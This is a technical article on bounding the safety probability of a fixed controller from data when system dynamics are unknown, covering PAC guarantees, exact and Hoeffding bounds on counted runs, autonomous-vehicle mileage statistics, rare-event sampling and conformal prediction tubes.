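# Verifying the safety probability of a fixed policy when the transition dynamics are unknown

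## The verification problem and what a sound guarantee says

Safety verification means showing that an automatically controlled system stays within acceptable limits, such as a drone avoiding walls, a car staying in its lane, or a room staying between two temperatures. Many such systems are stochastic, meaning that what happens next depends partly on chance, such as wind, sensor noise, or a motor that sometimes fails to respond. It is usually impossible to prove that these systems will always stay safe, so engineers instead ask how likely they are to stay safe for a stated length of time.

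Calculating the safety probability exactly requires an exact model of how the system moves, and often nobody has one. The controller may be a trained neural network that engineers do not intend to change, while everything they know about the machine and its surroundings comes from recorded behaviour. They must then use the recordings to calculate a lower bound that is very unlikely to exceed the true safety probability. Control theorists, statisticians and computer scientists have all worked on this problem, but their results are less alike than they look, because a phrase such as "safe with 95% confidence" can mean several different things.

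### The system, the policy and the safety probability

The state x is a list of numbers that describes the system at one time step, such as the position and speed of a cart. At each step a controller picks an action a, and the next state x' is drawn from a distribution that depends only on x and a. This distribution is called the transition kernel T, and T(A | x, a) is the probability that the next state lies in the set A. States, actions and a kernel make up a Markov decision process (the usual definition adds rewards, which aren't needed here). Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, equivalently write x' = F(x, a, v), where v is noise drawn independently at each step. F and the distribution of v together determine T.

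The problem also includes a set of safe states and a horizon H, the number of steps over which safety matters. The safety probability from a given start is the probability that the state lies in the safe set at every step from 0 to H. Leaving the set once counts as a failure, even if the system returns immediately. The horizon is finite because the safety probability over an infinite horizon can be zero. If the noise is added to the state and is unbounded, as Gaussian noise is, the system eventually leaves any bounded safe set.

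The policy π is the controller's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic Markov policy always picks the same action π(x) in a given state x, regardless of what happened before. Examples include a simple thermostat and a neural network that takes the state as input and returns the action with the highest score.

Under a fixed policy π, the action in state x is always π(x), so the decision process reduces to a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one and on chance. The chain's kernel, T(A | x, π(x)), is called the closed-loop kernel. For given initial states, the safety probability depends on the dynamics only through this kernel. For example, a system that moves by x' = x + a + v under the policy a = −x/2 has the same closed-loop kernel as one that moves by x' = x/2 + v whatever the controller does, so the two are equally safe. A verifier therefore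 does not need to learn how the system would respond to actions the policy never takes. However, data recorded under a different policy may contain little information about the closed-loop kernel.

Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that restricting attention to deterministic Markov policies does not lower the highest achievable safety probability, even compared with policies that randomise or remember the past. The proof needs some regularity, such as a kernel that varies continuously with state and action. Choosing randomly between two actions gives a risk somewhere between the risks of the two, so it cannot beat the safer of them. Memory does not help either, because the kernel depends only on the present state. Their policies may use a different rule at each step, but adding the step count to the state turns these into a single rule. Abate, Prandini and colleagues had already derived "maximally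 safe" Markov policies by dynamic programming in *Probabilistic reachability and safety for controlled discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2008), with temperature regulation as the case study.

A designer who cares only about safety and can observe the full state can therefore consider only deterministic policies without lowering the best achievable safety probability. A particular deterministic policy may still be unsafe.

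### The backward recursion

For a fixed policy and a known kernel, the safety probability follows from a calculation that starts at the horizon and works backwards. Let V(k, x) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state at some step from k to H, given that the system is in state x at step k. At the horizon there is nothing to calculate:

V(H, x) = 1 if x is unsafe, and 0 if x is safe.

For every earlier step,

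V(k, x) is 1 if x is unsafe. Otherwise, it is the average of V(k + 1, x') over next states x' drawn from the closed-loop kernel at x.

The safety probability from a start x₀ is then 1 − V(0, x₀).

A small example from Laurenti and Lahijanian illustrates this, and later sections return to it. The state is a single number that follows a random walk, x' = x + v, where v is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The safe set is the interval [−1, 1], the walk starts somewhere in [−0.25, 0.25], and the horizon is H = 10. The equation shows no controller, so one can read it as a closed loop that already includes the policy.

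At step 10, V is 0 inside [−1, 1] and 1 outside. If the walk is at 0.9 at step 9, it leaves at the top when v exceeds 0.1, which is one standard deviation. A normal variable does that with probability 0.159. Leaving at the bottom would take 19 standard deviations, which has negligible probability, so V(9, 0.9) = 0.159. The same calculation gives 0.023 at 0.8 and about 3 in 100 trillion at 0.25. At step 8, a walk at 0.9 may leave immediately, with probability 0.16, or land on a safe point and leave from there. The probability of the second case is the sum, over all safe landing points, of the chance of landing there times V(9, ·) at that point. This comes to 0.13, so V(8, 0.9) is about 0.29. Repeating the calculation for eight more steps gives V at step 0. The riskiest starts are the two ends of the starting interval, for which Laurenti and Lahijanian report a true safety probability of 0.9884.

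All of these numbers were computed from the kernel. The 0.159 is the upper tail of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the tail would be 0.309, and the safety probability over all ten steps would drop from 0.9884 to roughly 0.8. Every term in the recursion depends on how the closed loop moves, except the ones and zeros that mark unsafe and safe states at the start of the calculation.

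When the dynamics are known, software can verify a policy's safety probability even if the policy is a neural network. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker) introduced MOSAIC, which takes a trained network, a known model of the environment and the probabilities of actuator faults, groups the states into boxes, and computes upper bounds on the probability of failure. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the approach to policies that choose their actions at random.

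Even then, the answer is usually a bound rather than the exact value, because a continuous state space has infinitely many points at which to evaluate V. A lower bound is sound if it does not exceed the true safety probability. A sound bound can still be uninformative, since zero is a sound lower bound for every system. On the random walk, with the kernel fully known, Laurenti and Lahijanian obtained sound bounds ranging from 0 to 0.975, depending on the method.

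### Safety level and confidence

Without the kernel, the bound has to come from data, and data can mislead. A system with a safety probability of only 0.9 will complete twenty independent runs without a failure about 12 times in 100, and someone who saw one of those lucky series might easily conclude that it was nearly perfect. No procedure rules this out altogether. The most it can do is to make such errors rare, and so a guarantee from data contains two probabilities, one inside the other:

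Prob over data [ Prob over runs [ safe from step 0 to H ] ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner level, 1 − ε, is the lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe. The outer level, 1 − δ, is the confidence in the procedure, meaning the minimum probability that the sampled data lead to a true bound. Statisticians call such guarantees PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) pose their problem in this form in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. They draw samples of the noise, run a certification procedure on them, and require that with confidence at least 1 − δ over the samples, acceptance implies a safety probability of at least 1 − ε.

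Suppose ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and a thousand laboratories each collect their own data on the same system and apply the same procedure. On average, at most fifty of them will falsely certify that the system is safe with probability at least 0.99. The confidence level does not limit how far the true probability can fall below 0.99, so it might be 0.98 or 0.60.

Because the guarantee is an implication, its confidence limits how often the procedure accepts *and* is wrong, but not how often it is wrong *when* it accepts. A procedure that accepts one data set in twenty could be wrong every time it accepts and still have a confidence of 0.95. This matters if people try many controllers or data sets and publish only the ones that pass.

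The everyday statement "We are 95% confident that the robot will stay in its lane" is ambiguous. It could mean that the robot stays in its lane on 95% of runs, with no claim about the data. It could also mean that we have 95% confidence that the safety probability is above some unstated threshold. An engineer who needs a failure rate below one in a thousand cannot use the statement in either reading.

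Published work has similar trouble. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, verify a deterministic Markov policy without knowing the dynamics. They use conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's errors on held-out data into regions that should contain the true state at a chosen rate, 1 − α. They call 1 − α a confidence level, although it enters their result as a factor of the safety probability. Their theorem takes N sampled starting states, finds the share whose predicted regions all avoid the unsafe set, and bounds the safety probability from below by

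(share − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ).

Here δ is the chance of an unrepresentative sample of starts, and multiplying by 1 − δ does not remove that chance. The share comes from random draws, so a bad enough set of draws can push the product above the true value even with this factor included. The experiments use α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000, so the formula can never return more than about 0.83. If one keeps δ separate and assumes the conformal part holds, the same inputs allow up to 0.87, with 95% confidence over the draw of the starts. The merged formula is therefore somewhat pessimistic, and it also omits the caveat that the bound can fail if the sample of starts is unrepresentative.

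Some methods merge the two levels deliberately. Basic conformal methods give a marginal guarantee, which is a single probability over both the calibration data (the held-out data that set the size of the regions) and the new test case. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses one symbol for probability over the test case alone and for probability over both, and warns readers about this. A marginal guarantee of 0.9 is an average over calibration sets, so it would hold if half of all possible sets led to 0.99 and the other half to 0.81. Someone with only one calibration set can't tell from the guarantee which half it belongs to. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) gives the usual fix, which restores the two levels by holding the calibration set fixed and stating a safety level that is correct with probability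 at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set.

### Which starting states the number covers

The safety probability also depends on the initial state, so a single figure must summarize it across initial states. Average-start safety is the mean over a distribution of initial states, while worst-start safety is the lowest value over a set of them. Ma and colleagues use the average. Laurenti and Lahijanian use the worst case, as do Bacci and Parker in their 2022 paper, which requires the failure probability to be below the threshold for every possible initial state.

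On the random walk, the choice between average-start and worst-start safety makes little difference. The walk is safe with probability about 0.998 from the centre, about 0.995 on average over starts spread evenly across [−0.25, 0.25], and 0.9884 from the worst start, as already quoted. In other cases the gap can be enormous. If one start in a hundred always leads to a crash and the rest are harmless, average-start safety is 0.99 and worst-start safety is 0. The average may be the relevant figure for an operator whose vehicles start at random from the stated distribution, but not for a passenger whose vehicle starts from the bad state. It also has to be recomputed whenever the distribution of starts changes.

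A worst-start bound also requires a stronger confidence guarantee. Wu and colleagues (2026) state the problem with a confidence 1 − δ that applies to each starting state separately. If ten bounds each hold with confidence 0.95, the confidence that all ten hold can be as low as 0.5, and an interval contains infinitely many starting states. To cover them all at once, a method needs an argument that relates the starting states to one another.

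One intermediate option is the three-level guarantee in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). With confidence 1 − δ, at least a stated fraction of the states in the safe set have at least a stated probability of still being safe one step later. In the random walk, a state has a one-step safety probability of at least 0.99 if it lies at least 2.33 standard deviations from the edge. These states lie between −0.767 and 0.767 and make up about 77% of the safe set. Wu, Wagner and colleagues propose applying the guarantee afresh at each step, and argue that the current state is then probably one that meets the threshold. That argument seems too generous, because the 77% is a share of the safe set's volume rather than of the time the system spends there. A policy that steers the system along the edge would keep it among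 the other 23%.

### Chance, ignorance and partial knowledge

The walk's 1.16% risk of leaving the safe set from its worst starting point is aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from chance in the system itself and would remain even if the kernel were known perfectly. Not knowing whether the standard deviation is 0.1 or 0.2 is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. More data can reduce this ignorance and bring a sound bound closer to the true safety probability of 0.9884, but only a different policy or a different machine could raise that probability. Laurenti and Lahijanian address only aleatoric uncertainty. In their conclusion, they list uncertain dynamics as an open problem, especially when the noise is not simply added to the state.

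One can also assign probabilities to the unknown standard deviation, but this changes what the result means. Someone who thinks the two possible values equally likely would average 0.9884 and roughly 0.8 to get about 0.89. Neither possible system has that safety probability. The figure is reasonable for placing a bet, but it is not a sound bound if the standard deviation is 0.2, because the safety probability is then only roughly 0.8.

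Data alone cannot settle worst-start safety on a continuous state space. Suppose that engineers record 10,000 transitions from states scattered over [−1, 1]. Between two neighbouring samples there is always a gap that nobody has tried, and a system that jumped out of the safe set from every state in that gap would have produced the same recordings. Wu and colleagues observe in 2025 that methods for such black-box systems typically rely on strong prior knowledge to get from finitely many samples to the whole state space, and that strong guarantees are generally infeasible without it. Average-start safety needs less, since repeated runs from random starts measure it directly. Each method therefore begins with something that its users must already know or be willing to assume:

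- Independent runs: engineers can run the system repeatedly from starts that follow one fixed distribution, and no run affects another.
- A Lipschitz constant: a number L such that two states a distance d apart have successors at most L times d apart under the same noise.
- A complexity bound: a ceiling on how irregular the unknown dynamics can be, relative to a chosen family of smooth functions.
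- Known equations: the function F is known, and only the distribution of the noise v is missing.
- A prior: a probability distribution over possible dynamics that someone writes down before seeing the data.

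## Counting safe runs of the deployed system

The most direct way to bound the safety probability is to run the system many times and count how often it stays safe. Engineers draw the initial state of each run at random from the conditions of deployment, and a run counts as safe if the system stays in the safe set for all H steps. If the runs are independent and identically distributed, each one is a Bernoulli trial whose success probability is the safety probability. Statisticians have known since the 1930s how to bound this probability from the number of successes, and their method does not use the closed-loop kernel.

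When the runs come from an executable model, computer scientists call this method statistical model checking. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) reviewed the available tools in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* and found that many give wrong answers more often than their stated confidence allows. Tests of a robot on a track use the same arithmetic and are open to the same mistakes.

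### The exact bound

Suppose that s of N runs are safe. The share s/N is the obvious estimate of the safety probability, but it is too high about as often as it is too low, so it can't serve as a sound bound. For any candidate value p, a system whose safety probability is p produces s or more safe runs with probability

Σ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N − i), summed over i from s to N,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N runs are safe. This probability rises with p. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the value of p at which it equals δ, so any less safe system would have produced such a good record with probability below δ.

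The bound exceeds the true safety probability only if the observed record is so good that the system would match or beat it with probability below δ. Such records occur with probability at most δ, so the bound is correct with confidence at least 1 − δ, whatever the true safety probability is.

If 12 of 1,000 ten-step runs of the earlier random walk x' = x + v, starting from x = 0.25, leave [−1, 1], the observed share of safe runs is 0.988. With δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 0.981. A walk with exactly that safety probability would fail about 19 times in 1,000 runs on average, and would fail 12 times or fewer in only 5% of such series. Laurenti and Lahijanian report a true value of 0.9884.

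If no run fails, then s = N and the sum has only one term, p^N. Setting this equal to δ gives a lower bound of δ^(1/N) on the safety probability. With δ = 0.05, a thousand runs without a failure give a bound of 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.997. Because ln(1/0.05) is almost 3, the matching upper bound on the failure probability is close to 3/N. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million, engineers need about 3 million runs without a failure.

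Twenty clean runs give a lower bound of 0.861 on the safety probability. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives 0.832 for the same record because it uses a two-sided interval, which allocates half of δ to an upper bound. An engineer who only needs to know that the system is safe enough can use all of δ for the lower bound.

Many tools replace the exact calculation with the normal approximation, which subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error from the observed share of safe runs. For 12 failures in 1,000 runs, this gives a lower bound of 0.982, which is nearly right. But if all 1,000 runs are safe, the estimated standard error is zero and the lower bound is exactly 1. A system with a safety probability of 0.9999 completes 1,000 runs without a failure about 90% of the time. The method would therefore overstate its safety in about 90% of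 such tests, though a 95% confidence bound should do so in at most 5%. Budde and colleagues class the approximation and several refinements of it as unsound, and recommend the exact bound.

### Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler lower bound:

s/N − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

The formula of Ma and colleagues uses a two-sided version of the same square root. For 12 failures in 1,000 runs, the square root is 0.039, so the lower bound on the safety probability is 0.949. This bound is also sound, but it allows for a failure rate of about 5%, while the exact bound allows for less than 2%.

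The margin is so wide because it depends on the number of runs and not on their results. It has to be wide enough for a fair coin, whose results scatter the most. Over 1,000 tosses, the share of heads from a fair coin has a standard deviation of 0.016, while the share of safe runs in the random walk has a standard deviation of only 0.003. The loss is therefore worst for very safe systems, as these one-sided bounds at 95% confidence show:

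| Runs | Failures | Exact bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.861 | 0.726 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.997 | 0.961 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.981 | 0.949 |
| 100,000 | 1,160 | 0.988 | 0.985 |

Establishing a failure rate below one in a million with Hoeffding's bound would take 1.5 trillion clean runs. The bound is still useful for results that aren't simply yes or no, such as the fraction of a run that a robot spends near a wall, because it holds for averages of any quantity with known upper and lower limits.

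### What has to be true of the runs

Neither bound requires any assumption about the dynamics. The state can have any number of coordinates, and the system can jump abruptly from one region to another. Because each run contributes a single result, the system also need not be Markov. The policy can have memory, and the noise can be correlated from one step to the next.

The only assumption is that the runs are independent and come from deployment conditions. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption for robot trials. The tester doesn't need to know the distribution of starting states, but does need to be able to sample from it.

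*Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Suppose engineers make 1,000 clean runs over ten days, but the weather alone decides the outcome, so all runs on a given day succeed or fail together. The engineers then have only ten independent results, and the lower bound is 0.05^(1/10) = 0.74 instead of 0.997.

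Robot evaluations are often small. Snyder and colleagues put the usual number at 10 to 60 trials per setting, because someone has to reset the scene by hand each time. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) uses a pancake task to show why this matters, comparing records with the same success rate but different numbers of trials. Applying the exact bound to two of those records, both with a success rate of 83%, gives 0.42 for 5 successes in 6 trials and 0.78 for 150 successes in 180.

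### Reused runs, many candidates and early stopping

Engineers cannot certify a policy with the runs they used to produce it. Suppose they train a controller in simulation on 1,000 fixed combinations of starting state and noise, and stop training when it survives all of them. Its record is then 1,000 out of 1,000 by construction, however badly it behaves on a new combination. The zero-failure formula would still give 0.997, but it does not apply here because it assumes that the runs did not influence the choice of policy. The engineers have to fix the policy first and then collect fresh runs.

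Choosing among finished policies causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a team runs each of twenty policies 1,000 times, and each policy has a safety probability just below 0.997. Any one policy has about a 5% chance of having no unsafe runs, but the chance that at least one of them has none is 64%. If the team reports only that policy, with the usual bound of 0.997, it will often publish a false claim.

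The standard correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates, m. Each bound is then wrong with probability at most δ/m, so all m bounds hold together with confidence at least 1 − δ, and the team can report any of them. For twenty policies and δ = 0.05, each bound uses 0.0025, and 1,000 clean runs give a lower bound of 0.994 on the safety probability. Raising the bound back to 0.997 takes 2,000 clean runs. The number of runs needed per policy grows only logarithmically with m, so even a million candidates would increase it less than sixfold. Picking a winner on one batch of runs and testing it alone on a second batch, using the full δ, often takes fewer runs still.

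Ranking policies against one another is harder, because twenty policies form 190 pairs. *AnyRank* (2026) points out that dividing δ among those comparisons can make real differences hard to detect, and develops a sequential procedure as an alternative.

The third mistake is to stop when the result looks good. Suppose a team must show a safety probability of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. Under the exact bound, 299 runs with no failures are enough, as are 473 runs with at most one. Either plan is sound if the team commits to it beforehand. But a team that makes 299 runs, sees one failure and then decides to continue to 473 has two chances to pass. If the true safety probability is just below 0.99, the first chance produces a false certificate with probability 0.050 and the second adds 0.026, so the total risk is 7.6% instead of the stated 5%. Checking the result more often raises the risk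 further, and if the team recomputes the bound after every run and never has to stop, the bound is certain to exceed the true safety probability eventually.

Budde and colleagues show that it is also unsound to recompute the exact interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This rule ignores whether the result is good or bad, but the interval's width still depends on the share of safe runs so far. One sound alternative is to use part of δ for a pilot series and calculate from its rough estimate how many more runs are needed. Another is to fix the number of checks in advance and divide δ among them.

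Snyder and colleagues designed STEP, a test for comparing two policies. The evaluator sets the permitted false positive rate and the maximum number of trials in advance, and the test determines after each pair of trials whether to stop or continue. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to performance measures other than success or failure. Neither method directly gives a lower bound on one policy's safety probability, but both allow early stopping because, like dividing δ, they account before the first trial for every look at the data.

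### Road testing

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of counting. In the 2016 RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, treating each mile as a trial. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a failure, n failure-free miles demonstrate R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, which is the zero-failure formula solved for the confidence.

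In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars' death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same test would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

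Real cars will have some fatal crashes, which sharply increases the number of test miles needed. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate at the human level to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If cars had a death rate 20% below the human rate, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

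The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk and that the cars do not change during the test. The comparison with people also assumes that the human death rate is known exactly, which Kalra and Paddock considered optimistic because the rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 in two decades. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this study and similar ones used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash numbers. This objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which come from the binomial formula. It also matters little for the 8.8 and 11 billion miles, because each of those figures corresponds to nearly a hundred expected deaths.

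Commercial fleets have since driven distances that were out of reach in 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the 275 million death-free miles required, but it does not settle the question of fatalities, because Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. The company says its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result.

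Waymo's rate of crashes that cause serious injury or death is 95% below its human benchmark, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. With 3 observed crashes, the exact 95% upper bound on the expected number is 7.75, or 0.029 per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21. This bound uses the Poisson distribution, which the binomial approaches when trials are many and failures few. The count is strong evidence that the rate of these crashes is below the benchmark, provided that the benchmark is fair and the miles are close to independent. This evidence applies to the places where the cars have driven, and Waymo notes that none of those cities has appreciable snowfall.

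A count also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers judged which of 736 crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and kept 22%. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles, a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. A count of serious injuries leaves out unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), objects that aggregate safety dashboards can play these down.

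Software updates are a more basic difficulty because each release is a new policy, so strictly its count starts from zero. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. The pooled rate is a mileage-weighted average over past releases, and the latest one could be worse. A release with ten times the historical rate of serious crashes would cause about one every nine million miles, so it would probably complete its first million without any.

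According to Infobae, Waymo's total grew by 50 million miles between its last two reports. At that pace, a single release would have to stay unchanged for five or six reporting periods to accumulate 275 million miles. Waymo instead evaluates each new release before deployment, using separate methods. Applying the old count to new software assumes that the update did not make the cars less safe, which cannot be tested with the old count.

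### Other starts, longer horizons and other policies

The bound from counting applies only to the starting states used in the runs. The 1,000 runs of the random walk all started from x = 0.25, so they give a bound for that point only. We know from the equation of the walk, not from the runs, that 0.25 is one of the two worst starting points. Runs from random starts give a bound on average-start safety, but not on worst-start safety, however many runs there are. Engineers can test a short list of starts separately and divide δ among them, but they cannot cover a whole interval that way.

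Crash rates also vary by city. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. The overall figure of 68% is correct for the fleet's mix of miles, but it overstates the reduction for someone who rides only in San Francisco.

A count over ten steps also gives no useful lower bound for twenty. For the walk from 0.25, the twenty-step safety probability is between 0.92 and 0.93. Treating twenty steps as two runs of ten and squaring the ten-step probability gives 0.9884² = 0.977, which is too high. By step 10 many of the surviving walks have drifted towards an edge, so their next ten steps are riskier than the first ten. If the kernel is unknown, estimating twenty-step safety by counting requires runs of twenty steps.

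The count also does not carry over to a different policy, even one that looks nearly the same. *Physical AI* notes that changing how often a robot's controller acts, or how many past observations it receives, changes the system under evaluation. After either change, the controller would need new runs even if its network weights stayed the same.

### Rare failures

Three million failure-free runs of ten seconds each take almost a year, and if a single run fails, the team needs even more runs. When failures are very rare, nearly all of this time goes to runs without a failure. Importance sampling and splitting direct more of the effort toward failures.

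Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. In the random walk, a tester could raise the mean of the noise from 0 to 0.075 and keep its standard deviation the same. A walk starting at 0.25 then drifts towards the upper edge and reaches it within ten steps in more than half of the runs. Each failing run counts as less than one failure, with a weight equal to the probability density of its noise values under the true distribution divided by their density under the shifted one. A run that just reaches the edge on the tenth step has a weight of about 0.06. The average weight over all runs, with safe runs counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the true failure probability.

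With weights, the results are no longer zeros and ones, so the binomial confidence bound does not apply. Hoeffding's bound becomes useless because the possible weights span such a wide range. With the upward shift, a run that leaves at the bottom on the tenth step has a weight of about 200,000. Such runs almost never occur, and a tester who has not seen one may believe the estimate is far more precise than it is.

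Splitting does not change the noise, but divides a rare failure into more common stages. The tester chooses a series of levels that lead towards the unsafe set, such as distances from a wall. The first runs start normally, and the tester saves the state of each one that reaches the first level. New runs start from those saved states, and the tester records how many reach the second level before the horizon, repeating this until the last stage, which ends in the unsafe set. Multiplying together the shares of runs that pass each stage gives an estimate of the failure probability. If one run in ten passes each of six stages, the failure probability is one in a million, and 1,000 partial runs per stage are enough for about 100 to pass. The test then needs 6,000 partial runs instead of millions of complete ones. A sound confidence bound again takes extra work, because many of the later runs start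 from the same saved states and are not independent.

An absolute error of 0.01 is too large to be useful when the failure probability is one in a million, so, as Budde and colleagues note, users may want to specify a relative error for rare events. Importance sampling and splitting can each reduce the computation needed to reach that relative error, but only in a simulator that the tester controls. Importance sampling requires the true density of the noise to compute its weights, and splitting requires copying the complete state of the system and restarting it with fresh noise. Neither is possible with a real car in traffic, because the distributions of the wind and the other drivers' behavior are unknown and the tester cannot restore the exact positions of everyone on the road. A tester can build a simulator by making assumptions about the wind and the traffic, but the resulting bound then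 applies to the simulated car.

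## Conformal prediction around a learned model

Counting records only whether each run was safe and ignores the path the system took. Another approach uses the recorded paths to fit a model of the system. Engineers use the model to predict where the system will go from a given start, then measure on fresh runs how far the true states stray from the predictions. Conformal prediction uses these errors to compute a distance from the predicted path that the system will rarely exceed. If every state within that distance of the path is safe, then the system is nearly always safe. Ma and colleagues built a complete verification procedure on this idea and trained policies to pass it.

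### Turning held-out errors into a radius

Split conformal prediction, the most common version, divides the data into two parts. Engineers fit the model on the first part and then keep it fixed. They run it on the second part, the calibration data, and give each case a score, usually the size of the prediction error. The model does not have to be accurate, since a bad model only produces larger scores.

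Suppose that nine calibration runs give these errors, in metres and sorted by size:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.21.

The engineers want a radius that the error in a tenth run will exceed with probability at most α = 0.2. With n calibration scores in increasing order, conformal prediction uses the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n = 9, so the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the radius is the eighth-smallest error, 0.14 metres.

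The rule works because nothing distinguishes the tenth run from the other nine before anyone has looked at the errors. If all ten errors are sorted from smallest to largest, the new one is equally likely to land in any of the ten places. Ignoring ties, the new error is at most 0.14 exactly when it lands in one of the first eight places, which has probability 8/10. The formula uses n + 1 rather than n because it counts the new run as well.

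For α = 0.1, the same rule gives the ninth-smallest error, 0.21. For α = 0.05, it requires the tenth-smallest error, but there are only nine, so the radius is infinite. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* gives the minimum number of calibration scores as (1 − α)/α, which is 19 for α = 0.05.

The argument about places requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Scores from independent runs of the same distribution are exchangeable, but those from successive steps of one run are not. The error at step 41 depends on the error at step 40, and both are usually larger than the error at step 4. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka, 2026) likewise warns that dynamical systems typically violate exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction Regions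 for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier work in treating a whole run as one data point, so 1,000 runs of fifty steps count as 1,000 data points rather than 50,000.

The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets, so the radius from a single set often covers fewer new runs than promised. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that with 100 calibration runs and α = 0.05, coverage falls below 0.95 for 43.6% of calibration sets. In their simulation of a five-dimensional linear system, coverage fell short in 44.2% of 1,000 repeated calibrations.

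The remedy is to choose a larger score. From 100 runs, the marginal rule takes the fifth-largest score, while Huang and colleagues take the second-largest, which guarantees coverage of at least 0.95 with 95% confidence. Coverage then fell below 0.95 in only 3.7% of the repetitions. The final predicted region had 27% more volume, but the difference shrank to 3% with 5,000 calibration runs. This choice of score uses the same binomial calculation as the method of counting safe runs, but counts runs that stay within the radius.

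### Building and checking the tube

Ma and colleagues use a neural network that predicts a single next state from a state and an action. To predict a run, they start from the true initial state, use the policy to choose an action, and apply the model to get the next state. They repeat this from each predicted state until they reach the horizon. The prediction is a single path even if the real system is random, so the radius has to cover the noise as well as the model's errors.

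They repeat this for every calibration run and record the error at each step. They use these errors to choose a radius for each step, and the regions of that radius around the predicted states form a prediction tube. They want the true trajectory to stay inside the tube at every step with probability at least 1 − α. A run can leave the tube at any step, so separate guarantees for each step are not enough, and Ma and colleagues try two ways of covering all the steps jointly.

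One option is the union bound, which allows each of the H steps a probability α/H of leaving the tube, so the probability of leaving at any step is at most α. For α = 0.1 and H = 50, each step is allowed 0.002, and with 1,000 calibration runs the radius at each step is the second-largest error at that step. Beyond 100 steps, 1,000 runs are too few and the radius becomes infinite. The bound is loose when the same few runs leave the tube at many steps. If a gust at step 5 pushes a drone off course for the rest of a 50-step run, the union bound counts each of the 45 later steps separately.

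The other way, due to Cleaveland and colleagues, gives each run one score,

max(w₁e₁, w₂e₂, …, w_H e_H),

where e_t is the error at step t and w_t is a weight. The conformal rule turns these scores into one threshold C, and the radius at step t is C/w_t. There is now only one event to control, so nobody has to divide α. The weights matter because errors usually grow with time. With equal weights, the first step would get the same wide radius as the last. If errors at step 50 are typically ten times those at step 5, giving step 5 ten times the weight makes its radius ten times smaller. Cleaveland and colleagues find the weights by optimization on one part of the calibration data and compute C on the rest. Weights tuned to a set of runs make the scores of those same runs look too small, so one cannot use them again for the threshold.

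For each start in a fresh sample, the verifier rolls out the model and checks whether the tube is clear, meaning that it doesn't touch the unsafe set at any step. When safety means a limit on one coordinate, the verifier only has to compare numbers. For example, if the predicted angle of a pole is 0.12 radians and the tube's radius is 0.05, the true angle should be at most 0.17, which is within a limit of 0.2. For curved constraints, Ma and colleagues suggest neural-network verification software such as α,β-CROWN. Their formula for the safety probability then uses the share of starts with clear tubes, minus a margin for sampling error.

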